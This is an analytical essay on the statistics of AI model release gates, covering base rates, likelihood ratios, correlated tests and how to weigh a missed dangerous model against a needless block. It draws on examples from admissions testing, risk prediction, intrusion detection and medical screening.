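The argument applies to a release gate if "qualified applicant" means "safe model" and "admit" means "release". Schonemann and Heene treat being qualified as the positive result, so their names for the two errors are the reverse of those for a release gate.

| Graduate admissions | Release gate |
|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are qualified | Share of models that are safe, 1 − *b* |
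| Quota | Share of models that the gate releases, 1 − *q* |
| False positive: the school admits an unqualified applicant | False negative: the gate releases a dangerous model |
| False negative: the school rejects a qualified applicant | False positive: the gate blocks a safe model |
| Hit rate: share of qualified applicants who pass | Share of safe models that the gate releases |

In these terms, their illustration has a base rate of 40% and a block rate of 70%. Out of every 100 models, the gate blocks 30 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones, so it fails Meehl and Rosen's condition. The 1,000-model example is far more extreme because 99% of its models are safe. The gate makes the correct decision for 89.9% of the models, while releasing every model would be correct for 99%, so the gain by Schonemann and Heene's measure is about −9 points.

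The hit rate is the share of qualified applicants who pass. In the GRE illustration it is 20 out of 60, or a third. In *Hit-Rate Bias in Mental Testing*, Schonemann and Thompson (1996) derived an approximation that gives the hit rate from the correlation, the base rate and the quota, and used it to study how errors fall on different groups. They found that qualified people in low-scoring groups typically have a lower hit rate than those in high-scoring groups, and that raising the pass mark typically widens the gap.

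Schonemann and Heene cite an example from college admissions. When researchers used scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, along with applicants' high school rank, the proportion of false negatives rose from 17% to 28% among Black applicants and stayed at 13% among white applicants.

A count of a gate's errors can hide the same kind of unevenness. The gate in the example releases 90% of safe models, but it might release nearly all safe general-purpose assistants and block most safe models built for biological research. The count would be the same if the gate blocked 10% of safe models of every type, but biologists would have more models to use.

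### What "random admission" means

Schonemann and Heene score random admission at 60% because 60% of applicants admitted by lottery would be qualified. This figure is not comparable to the test's 50%, because it is a share of only the admitted applicants, while the test's figure is a share of all applicants, admitted or rejected.

Suppose the school filled its 30 places by lottery. On average, it would admit 18 qualified applicants and 12 unqualified ones, and reject 42 qualified applicants and 28 unqualified ones. It would decide correctly on 18 + 28 = 46 applicants, compared with 50 for the test. Of the applicants it admitted, 60% would be qualified, compared with 67% for the test.

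A policy that ignores the test can be right for 60 of the 100 applicants only if the school admits all of them. "Random admission" in Schonemann and Heene's paper is therefore the admissions version of the release-all policy. In all 75 combinations of correlation, base rate and quota in their full table, the test makes more correct decisions than a lottery with the same quota. At a correlation of 0.15, the advantage is three to five percentage points.

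Graduate schools usually cannot admit everyone. If there are 30 places for 100 applicants, the realistic alternatives to the test are other ways of choosing 30 people. Comparing the test with admitting everyone counts the shortage of places against the test. Even a perfect test would fail this comparison if the school were selective enough. With 10 places and 60 qualified applicants out of 100, a school using a perfect test would admit 10 qualified people, correctly reject the 40 unqualified ones and turn away the other 50 qualified ones. It would make 50 correct decisions, compared with 60 under "random admission", which admits everyone.

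An AI developer has no fixed number of places to fill, so it could adopt a policy of releasing every model that reaches the gate. Schonemann and Heene's comparison is therefore more relevant to release gates than to the test they wrote about, provided that nobody calls that policy random.

### Why a gate with positive phi beats an equal-rate lottery

A simple proof shows that the result for the 75 combinations is no accident. Let *c* be the share of all models that a policy correctly blocks. Its misses are then *b* − *c* and its false positives *q* − *c*, so its error rate is

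(*b* − *c*) + (*q* − *c*) = *b* + *q* − 2*c*.

A lottery that blocks the same share of models as the gate has the same *b* and *q*. It correctly blocks a share of *qb* on average. Subtracting the gate's error rate from the lottery's leaves 2(*c* − *qb*). The formula for phi has *c* − *qb* as its numerator, so

errors the gate avoids = 2 × phi × √(*qb*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)).

The square root is positive as long as the gate blocks some but not all models, and some but not all models are dangerous. The gate then makes fewer errors than the equal-rate lottery whenever phi is above zero, however rare dangerous models are. In the example, it makes about 14 fewer errors per 1,000 models.

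For a given base rate and block rate, the correlation phi is proportional to the number of errors the gate avoids compared with blocking the same number of models at random. Phi does not measure how the gate's errors compare with those from blocking fewer models, or none.

### Six policies compared

A developer could run a lottery with any block rate. The base-rate lottery blocks models at random at the base rate, here 1%. A developer could also toss a fair coin for each model. The following table gives the average results per 1,000 models when 10 are dangerous.

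| Policy | Models blocked | Misses | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-all | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Base-rate lottery | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| The gate | 107 | 2 | 99 | 101 |
| Equal-rate lottery | 107 | 8.9 | 105.9 | 114.9 |
| Fair coin | 500 | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Block everything | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 990 |

Of the policies that ignore the test, releasing every model and the base-rate lottery make fewer total errors than the gate, while the equal-rate lottery, the fair coin and blocking every model make more. A lottery makes fewer total errors than the gate if it blocks less than about 9.3% of models, and more if it blocks a larger share.

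The base-rate lottery makes few errors only because it blocks few models. When only 1% of models are dangerous, each model that a lottery blocks adds 0.98 errors on average, because the block is nearly always a mistake. A lottery therefore makes fewer errors the less it blocks, and the fewest when it blocks nothing. Of the 100 dangerous models in every 10,000, the base-rate lottery catches one on average, while the gate would catch 80.

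The base-rate lottery also loses its advantage over the gate as dangerous models become more common. With the example's sensitivity and false-positive rate, this happens at a base rate of about 5.6%. Between 5.6% and 11.1%, the gate makes fewer errors than the lottery but more than releasing every model.

In the GRE illustration, a lottery that admits 60% of applicants, the same share as are qualified, would make the right decision for 52 of 100 applicants, slightly better than the test's 50. Schonemann and Heene's claim is therefore true for this random policy. But the lottery admits twice as many people as the test does. If the school used the test to admit 60% of applicants, it would make the right decision for 56.

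### The gate with the fewest errors

With the stricter threshold from the discussion of phi, which blocks 1% of safe models, the gate makes about 16 errors per 1,000 models instead of 101, still more than the 10 errors from releasing every model. If the scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier, the gate makes the fewest errors when the threshold is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean score of safe models. It then makes about 9.3 errors per 1,000 models, slightly fewer than releasing every model.

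So the test contains enough information to meet Meehl and Rosen's condition, but hardly anyone would want the resulting gate. On average, it blocks 1.4 dangerous models and 0.6 safe ones, and it releases more than eight of the ten dangerous models, compared with two for the original gate.

This is a problem for the last step of the argument, which would replace correlation with error counts. If the developer adds up all the errors, the best gate almost never blocks anything, because a needless delay counts as much as a catastrophe. The developer has to count the two kinds of error separately until someone decides how much each matters. Petersen makes the same point about screening for HIV, which can be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, because a missed infection is much worse than a false alarm.

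## How sharply a test must discriminate when danger is rare

A developer cannot make dangerous models more common, so for most of its blocks to be correct, it needs a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones. The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, measures how well a test separates the two. The gate in the 1,000-model example has a ratio of 80% / 10% = 8, meaning it is eight times as likely to block a dangerous model as a safe one.

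### From odds to a requirement

The ratio is easiest to use with odds. Before the evaluation, the odds that a model is dangerous are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A block multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which makes them 8 to 99. Eight out of 107 is 7.5%, the same positive predictive value as before. In general,

odds of danger after a block = likelihood ratio × *b* / (1 − *b*).

A blocked model is more likely to be dangerous than safe if these odds are above 1, which requires

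likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*) / *b*.

The ratio therefore has to exceed 9 at a base rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The example gate's ratio of 8 falls just short at 10%, but it would need to be about 12 times as high at 1% and about 125 times as high at 0.1%. This is Meehl and Rosen's condition, rearranged so that the left side depends only on the test and the right side only on how rare danger is.

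Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, extends the requirement to any target for the positive predictive value. If the target is α, the likelihood ratio must be at least α / (1 − α) times (1 − *b*) / *b*. The formula gives these values:

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% correct blocks | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 171 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 441 |
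| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 999 | 8,991 |

The 25% column matters because a developer who worries more about releasing a dangerous model than about blocking a safe one may accept a gate whose blocks are usually wrong. The example gate, with its ratio of 8, meets the 25% target at a base rate of 5% but not at 2%.

At a base rate of 1% and with the example's sensitivity of 80%, a gate meets the 50% target only if it blocks at most 8 of the 990 safe models (0.8%), instead of 99.

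A developer can raise the ratio without improving the test by raising the threshold. Under the normal curves assumed earlier, a threshold that blocks 1% of safe models has a ratio of about 42. To reach 99, the developer has to raise the threshold until the gate blocks only 0.25% of safe models, at which point it catches only a quarter of the dangerous ones. Judging a gate therefore requires both the ratio and the sensitivity.

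Rescaling a test's scores does not make it discriminate better. Developers of prediction tools often recalibrate scores, converting them so that a stated risk of 10% comes true about 10% of the time. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at every threshold as long as the conversion keeps the cases in the same order, because the same cases lie above the threshold before and after. Recalibration makes the probabilities more accurate but adds no information about which models are dangerous.

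Even experts often overestimate the share of positive results that are correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes breast cancer screening with the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and base rate as the example gate. When physicians are asked what share of women who test positive have cancer, they often give the test's sensitivity, 80%, but the correct answer is about 7%.

### What predictors of violence and suicide achieve

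Courts and hospitals have used risk scores for decades and can often check what happened afterwards, so their records give some idea of how high a ratio is realistic.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Pollanen calculated its likelihood ratio for violent crime from records that the news organization ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The tool labelled 39.6% of the people who went on to commit a violent offence "high risk", and 9.2% of those who did not, which gives a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). In these data, 17.3% of all defendants reoffended violently, compared with 47% of those labelled high risk.

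Arrests for violent felonies while a defendant awaits trial are much rarer, typically 2% to 5%. Pollanen projected what the same ratio would mean at these rates. The last row shows how many people a court would have to detain to prevent one violent offence if it detained everyone with the label.

| Base rate | 17.3% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct high-risk labels | 47% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
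| People detained per offence prevented | 2.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Only the figures for 17.3% come from observed outcomes. The others assume that the tool would separate people equally well for rarer, more serious offences, which nobody has shown.

One objection is that judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so arrests among the people they release understate the true base rate. Pollanen replies that the correction would have to be enormous. Doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% lowers the required ratio from 32 to about 16, and he estimates that current tools achieve roughly 2 to 6.

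The ratio also depends on the threshold. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted "medium" scores as predictions of violence too. With that lower threshold, the tool flagged 53% of violent reoffenders and 28% of everyone else, for a ratio of only 1.9, and 20% of its flags were correct. Part of the gap between 20% and 47% comes from the low base rate, because only about 11% of the people in ProPublica's count reoffended violently. At that base rate, even a ratio of 4.3 would make only 36% of the flags correct.

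Disagreements about base rates are a good reason to report the ratio separately. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its data set on reoffending of all kinds. The mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the positive predictive value, but hardly affected the false-positive and false-negative rates.

A single ratio can still hide large differences between groups. Pollanen gives the example of a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests, and catches 62.4% of future offenders in each of two groups. The groups offend equally often, but police watch one more closely, so 35% of its harmless members have any given marker, compared with 15% in the other group. The ratio is 57 in the less policed group and 4.2 in the more policed one, so at a base rate of 3%, 64% of the flags are correct in the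 first group and 11% in the second. A release gate that counts warning signs could be just as uneven between types of model.

Predictions of suicide and self-harm have a similar record, even when they use machine learning. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, close to the example gate's 8. They concluded that the algorithms did no better than traditional questionnaires and were too inaccurate for screening.

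Two studies in their table show how easily a test can look better than it is. Cansel (2023) and Coley (2021) both had a ratio of 6.2. In Cansel's study, 84% of positive predictions were correct, because the researchers had chosen participants so that 45% had attempted suicide. Coley's study followed ordinary outpatients, of whom 0.7% harmed themselves, and 4% of positive predictions were correct. An AI developer who tests an evaluation on a collection of models, half of them dangerous by design, will get a similarly inflated result.

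A few of the pooled studies did much better. Ben-Ari (2015) reached a ratio of 55 among American veterans of the Gulf War, and 60% of the positive predictions were correct, but the algorithm found only 27% of the veterans who harmed themselves. The table also lists a ratio of 853 for a study of 3.75 million patients, which calls for caution because it is so far from all the others. Only 14% of the positive predictions in that study were correct, because suicide within 90 days was so rare.

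### Intrusion detection

The problem is more extreme in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day. If it suffers two break-ins a day and each leaves traces in ten entries, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. An alarm is then more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio is above about 50,000.

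Axelsson asked how accurate an intrusion detector must be to be useful. If it catches 70% of intrusions and raises a false alarm for 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, 58% of its alarms are correct. Catching every intrusion would raise that share only to 66%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower the share to about 2%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate, and the same is true of a release gate when dangerous models are rare.

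He then compared this target with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Three others came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. So very high ratios are possible in practice, at least on test data. But the detectors in the DARPA evaluation did much worse on new attacks, and Axelsson suspected that their false-alarm rates looked low partly because the harmless traffic had hardly changed between training and testing. Both worries apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation whenever a new generation of AI models appears.

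Axelsson also worried about how people respond to false alarms, because studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that operators stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms are false. At the example gate, about twelve of every thirteen blocks are mistakes, and a committee that learned this could easily start approving models the gate had blocked.

Security teams can take a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. For an AI developer, the obvious middle course is to test further after a bad result.

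### Three tests instead of one

Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argue that rare events are hard to predict only when the prediction relies on a single indicator. In their example, 100 people in 100,000 are cases, and a yes-or-no rule with three variables finds 70% of them with no false positives. At that base rate, a gate's true-positive rate must be 999 times its false-positive rate for half its flags to be correct. The three-variable rule exceeds any such threshold because its false-positive rate is zero.

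The example shows that a combination of tests can discriminate sharply enough, but useful combinations may still be hard to find. The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed used many variables, and most stayed below 10.

Suppose the developer has three tests, each with the example's sensitivity of 80% and false-positive rate of 10%, and suppose their mistakes are independent. A safe model then has a 10% chance of a bad result on each test, whatever the other tests found, and the same goes for a dangerous model and its 80%. The developer still has to choose how many bad results it takes to block a model. Per 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, the average results are:

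| The gate blocks a model if | Misses | False positives | Likelihood ratio | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only test flags it | 2 | 99 | 8 | 7.5% |
| any of three tests flags it | 0.1 | 268 | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| at least two of three flag it | 1.0 | 28 | 32 | 24% |
| all three flag it | 4.9 | 1 | 512 | 84% |

If all three tests must flag a model before the gate blocks it, the ratios multiply: 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, well above the 99 that a base rate of 1% requires. The gate then makes about 6 errors per 1,000 models, fewer than the 10 from releasing everything, but nearly half of the dangerous models get through. If one flag is enough to block a model, almost no dangerous models get through, but the gate blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring two flags out of three reduces both kinds of error compared with the single test, which cannot be done by moving that test's threshold.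 The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other.

The developer can get the same result as the strictest rule with fewer tests by running them one after another. The first test flags 107 models, and only those take the second. About 16 of them fail again and take the third. That makes roughly 1,120 tests instead of 3,000. OpenAI's automated evaluations and deep dives follow this pattern. The whole sequence can't be more sensitive than its first test, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low and let the later tests clear the safe models.

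HIV programmes already adjust the length of such a sequence to the base rate. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2019) recommended that countries diagnose HIV after two positive tests in a row, or three where fewer than 5% of people have the virus, to keep at least 99% of diagnoses correct. By the formula above, this requires a ratio of about 1,900 at a base rate of 5% and about 9,800 at 1%. WHO (2023) still warns that the positive predictive value of the two-test strategy "drops considerably" when prevalence is below 5%.

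Adding tests can also make a release gate less accurate if the developer doesn't adjust the rule for blocking a model. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a surveillance system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average person matches five by chance. Doubling the number of indicators while leaving the threshold at 15 would raise this to more than 80,000. False positives will grow in the same way if a developer keeps adding evaluations but still blocks any model that gets a fixed number of bad results.

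### When tests make the same mistakes

All of these gains assumed that the tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic for AI evaluations. A model that has learned a lot of textbook biology may do well on several tests of weapons knowledge without being much practical help to anyone. A dangerous model that answers one style of question badly may look harmless on every test written in that style. In the worst case, three tests have exactly the same errors and together provide no more information than one.

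For the cases in between, Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, uses a one-factor model, which banks also use to estimate how many borrowers will default together. Each AI model has a hidden quantity θ that affects its results on every test, and each test adds some luck of its own:

score on a test = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × luck on that test.

Both θ and the luck follow a standard normal distribution. Each test applies a cut-off to the score, chosen to give that test the desired error rates. ρ is the latent correlation between two tests among models of the same kind, for example among safe models only, whereas the latent correlation of 0.70 discussed earlier related scores to danger. The tests are independent once θ is known, so one can calculate the result for each value of θ and average the results over the distribution of θ.

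Applied to the three tests above, with a gate that blocks only if all three flag a model, this gives:

| Latent correlation between the tests | Misses | False positives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 1 | 512 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 7 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 15 | 39 |
| 1 | 2 | 99 | 8 |

A latent correlation of 0.3 is enough to bring the ratio below 99. The gate then makes about 11 errors per 1,000 models, more than releasing every model would, although each test is as accurate as before. It misses slightly fewer dangerous models, because they now tend to fail all the tests together. Under the opposite rule, which blocks a model if any test flags it, correlation increases misses, from 0.1 dangerous models per 1,000 to about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.5.

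Pollanen's own calculations concern a developer whose training run has produced 1,000 unacceptable versions of a model and 10 acceptable ones. Each test passes 30% of the bad versions and fails 5% of the good ones, and the gate releases a version only if it passes at least *r* of *k* tests. The developer wants 99% of the released versions to be good. Since there are 100 bad versions for each good one, a good version has to be about 10,000 times as likely to be released as a bad one.

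With independent tests and a rule that every test must be passed, eight tests are enough. They release 0.3⁸, or 0.0066%, of the bad versions and 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the good ones. Correlation makes the same target much more expensive:

| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Good versions released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
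| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers grow so fast because the bad versions that survive the first few tests are mostly those with flaws that the whole set of tests is poor at detecting. Each further test therefore removes few of them but still fails some good versions.

If the tests are independent, the developer can avoid most of this loss by tolerating a few failures. With 20 tests, a rule that requires 15 passes meets the target and releases nearly all of the good versions, while requiring all 20 would release only 36% of them. Pollanen proves that if the correlation is the same among good and bad versions, a stricter rule always makes the released versions more trustworthy. A developer who cares only about trustworthiness will therefore demand a perfect record, however many good versions that rejects. Pollanen instead recommends the most lenient rule that still meets the target. But at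 a correlation of 0.3, no rule with 20 tests meets the target, and with 80 tests only requiring a perfect record does.

Guessing the correlation wrong can be worse than choosing the wrong rule. In another of his examples, a team has 500 versions, 10 of them good, and releases those that pass all 12 of its tests. It assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 94% of the released versions to be good. If the true correlation is 0.4, only 62% are, and the expected number of bad releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. Requiring 11 passes instead of 12, with the correlation at 0.2, would have lowered that percentage about half as much. Measuring the correlation requires examples that the developer already knows to be good or bad, and certifying a gate directly can take hundreds of thousands of them.

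These figures describe one kind of dependence, and Pollanen uses a counterexample to show that dependence doesn't always hurt. Imagine two tests that each flag half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless alone. But if the two results always agree for safe models and always disagree for dangerous ones, the tests together separate the two groups perfectly. Vanderplas and Vanderplas's claim about combinations is most plausible in cases like this, where the pattern of results carries information that no single result does. However, a developer would need a reason to expect such a pattern, and similar evaluations of the same capability are more likely to err together.

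### Reversing the imbalance

Pollanen's numbers do not apply directly to a release gate for dangerous models, because in his pool the good versions are the rare ones. In the 1,000-model example, 990 models are safe, so a developer who wants 99% of its released models to be safe would meet that target by releasing all of them untested.

His gate, which demands a perfect record on eight independent tests, would stop practically all 10 dangerous models at his error rates, but it would also block about 333 of the 990 safe ones. Only 3% of the blocked models would be dangerous. With the 74 tests needed at a correlation of 0.3, the gate would block about 700 safe models, and with the 5,182 needed at 0.5, it would block about 890.

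When dangerous models are rare, blocking a model requires many agreeing tests. Pollanen's results apply to blocking if we swap the safe and dangerous models, along with their error rates. Suppose each test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, there are 100 safe models for each dangerous one, and the gate blocks a model only if every test flags it. For 99% of its blocks to be correct, the developer would again need 8 tests if they are independent, 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at 0.5. After this swap, the last column of his table gives the share of dangerous models that the gate stops, which is 66% with 8 tests, 30% with 74 and 10% with 5,182.

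## Weighing a missed danger against a needless block

The three-test rule that blocks a model only if every test flags it makes about 6 errors per 1,000 models, compared with 101 for the single test. But nearly 5 of those 6 errors are releases of dangerous models. Adding up errors treats releasing a dangerous model as no worse than blocking a harmless one, which almost nobody believes.

Machine-learning researchers often make the same assumption by ranking tests on accuracy, the share of correct decisions. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

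### The loss ratio

The obvious remedy is to give the two errors different weights. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive. If a false positive costs 1 unit, then

cost of a policy = false positives + L × misses.

Per 1,000 models, the example gate has a total loss of 99 + 2L, compared with 10L for releasing every model and 990 for blocking every model. The gate therefore has a lower loss than releasing everything if L is above 99/8, or about 12.4, and a lower loss than blocking everything if L is below 891/2, or about 446.

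Both limits come from the original table. The gate blocks 12.4 safe models for every dangerous one it stops, so it is worth using only if stopping one dangerous model justifies that many needless blocks. It also releases 446 safe models for every dangerous one it misses. If one miss is worse than 446 needless blocks, the developer should not trust a pass.

The next table gives the loss per 1,000 models for this gate and several alternatives. The fourth row uses the same test and the normal curves assumed earlier, but with the threshold that minimizes the loss for each value of L. The last three rows assume the three tests make independent mistakes.

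| Policy | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Block everything | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| The example gate | 101 | 119 | 299 | 2,099 |
| Same test, cheapest threshold | 9.3 | 67 | 287 | 663 |
| Block if any of three tests flags | 268 | 269 | 276 | 348 |
| Block if at least two flag | 29 | 38 | 132 | 1,068 |
| Block if all three flag | 6 | 50 | 489 | 4,881 |

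Blocking only when all three tests agree makes the fewest errors of any policy in the table (first column). At L = 100, however, its loss is 489 units, compared with 299 for the single test, which makes 17 times as many errors. The single test has the lower loss whenever L is above about 34.

The fourth row also shows that a test can be useful even if it does badly at one threshold. At L = 10, the example gate produces a larger loss than releasing everything, but requiring stronger evidence to block a model reduces the loss to 67. At L = 1,000, using the same test but blocking on much weaker evidence produces a smaller loss than blocking everything, although the gate then holds back about half of all safe models.

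For any gate, the window is

(1 − *b*)/*b* × false-positive rate / sensitivity < L < (1 − *b*)/*b* × (1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − sensitivity).

Both limits rise by the same factor as dangerous models become rarer. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the window runs from 1.1 to 41 if 10% of models are dangerous, and from 125 to about 4,500 if 0.1% are. The upper limit is 36 times the lower one at any base rate, because that ratio depends only on the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

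### How much evidence a release needs

The same reasoning works for one model at a time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines L in this way and compares the expected costs of the two choices. Releasing a model costs L times the probability that it is dangerous, and blocking it costs 1 times the probability that it is safe. Releasing is the cheaper choice if

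odds of danger after the evaluation ≤ 1/L.

Since the likelihood ratio of the result multiplies the prior odds, the developer should release the model only if that ratio is no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds).

For a model that passes the example gate, the ratio is the share of dangerous models that pass (20%) divided by the share of safe models that pass (90%), or 0.22. A pass lowers the odds of danger from 1:99 to 1:446, and a block raises them to 1:12.4. Kaur's rule therefore gives the same window, in which a developer should follow the gate's result, whether pass or block, if L is between 12.4 and 446. Without a test, the odds stay at 1:99, and releasing the model is right only if L is at most 99.

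Kaur's own illustration is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay and starts from even odds. The threshold τ is then 0.01, meaning that the evidence has to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. One pass at the example gate would fall far short. Even three independent passes would give only 0.011. But if the regulator started from odds of 1 to 99, τ would be 0.99, and almost any reassuring result would do. (Kaur goes on to calculate how many test prompts a given τ requires.)

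The starting odds therefore matter exactly as much as L. Two people who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree a hundredfold about how much evidence a release needs, if their starting odds differ by that much.

A reliability target also implies a loss ratio. Pollanen's target of 99% good releases is the same one Kaur's rule gives when L is 99.

### Decision curves

Few people could name a precise value for L. Medicine has the same difficulty, so Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, calculated a test's value over a range of trade-offs. They started from the threshold probability, which is the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment. Someone with a threshold of 10% accepts nine needless treatments for one necessary one, and so considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold probability equals 1/(1 + L).

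The value of a test at a given trade-off is its net benefit:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives / L.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of 100 men who might need a biopsy for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker flags 22 of those 25 men and 50 of the other 75. If a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive tumour, L is 9. The net benefit of biopsying everyone is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men, and the net benefit of using the marker is 22 − 50/9 = 16.4. The marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone because it spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses 3 tumours, which is worthwhile only if L is below about 8.3.

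A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody, which here mean blocking every model and releasing every model. The gate's net benefit per 1,000 models is 8 − 99/L. This is zero at the lower end of the window and 7.0 at L = 100, the same as for a gate that stops seven dangerous models and blocks no safe ones. Blocking every model has a net benefit of only 0.1 at L = 100, but a higher net benefit than the gate from L = 446 upward.

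The usual threshold-probability axis suits biopsy decisions better than AI release decisions. Vickers and colleagues plot thresholds up to 20%, but the example gate's entire window lies between 0.2% and 7.5%, and every loss ratio above 100 corresponds to a threshold below 1%. A logarithmic scale for L would be easier to read. Another option is a cost curve, which shows loss instead of benefit; *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares the two kinds of curve.

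A single summary number still depends on a choice of L but hides it. The Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities, is equivalent to averaging a test's losses over all threshold probabilities from 0 to 1. That gives half of the weight to values of L below 1, at which a needless block is worse than a released danger, and only 1% to values above 100. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a plausible range instead. They also explain that the area under the ROC curve can be read as a similar average with weights set by the test's own scores, so nobody chose how the gate's area of 0.93 weights the two errors.

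### Can L justify any decision?

A sceptic could object that this only moves the arbitrariness into the choice of L. In the example, a developer who wants to release a model can set L at 10, which makes releasing everything better than using the gate. An opponent can set it at 1,000, which makes blocking everything better. Medicine has the same problem. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio "typically subjective" and says it is likely to vary between clinicians and between patients.

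The best reply is to publish the whole range of L for which the gate is worth using. People who can't agree whether L is 80 or 150 may still agree that it lies between 12.4 and 446, which is enough to justify using the gate. In the biopsy example, the urologist also has to defend only a range. He puts the lowest sensible threshold at 5%, roughly the share of 70-year-olds who have the disease, because a lower one would mean biopsying almost every man of that age, which doctors don't do. He sets the upper end at 20% because he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a higher risk.

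Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, add that someone who has no idea of the right threshold cannot use a test to make decisions. The same applies to AI developers. Any developer who sets a threshold acts as if the loss ratio L had some value, even if they never state it. Under the normal curves assumed earlier, the example gate's threshold minimizes expected loss if L is about 62.

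A developer that publishes a range can choose its ends to suit the conclusion, so it should fix them before seeing the results. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of rules for allocating donated kidneys, does this with seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9. A developer can also adjust the base rate instead of L. The example gate is worth using if L multiplied by the prior odds of danger lies between 0.125 and 4.5, so halving the assumed odds has the same effect as halving L. The window for L is therefore informative only when reported with the base rate used to calculate it.

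A large L also makes the result depend heavily on a few misses. At L = 100, one more miss adds 100 units, about as much as all 99 false positives together. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an example from gates that decide whether to act on an AI system's answer or send it to a human reviewer. When one wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, a threshold fitted to half of the data depended on a handful of errors. For one system, that threshold's average loss on new data was 0.90 per case, compared with 0.59 for a threshold calculated directly from the 100-to-1 ratio. A developer with few known dangerous models would be wise to calculate its threshold directly from L, if it trusts its probabilities.

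### What a needless block costs

L depends as much on the cost of a needless block as on the cost of a catastrophe, but most discussion of L is about the catastrophe, and developers rarely estimate the cost of a block. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous release has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $20 billion. If a needless block costs $100 million, L is 200 and the example gate is worth having. If it costs $2 billion, L is 10 and the gate does more harm than good.

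Some of the harm from a needless block falls on people who would have benefited from the model. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also counts future generations would treat extinction as a much greater loss and reach a much higher L. Part of the disagreement about L is therefore ethical, and better data won't settle it. Bostrom's argument also concerns a technology that might greatly extend life, so it barely applies to holding back one ordinary model for a month.

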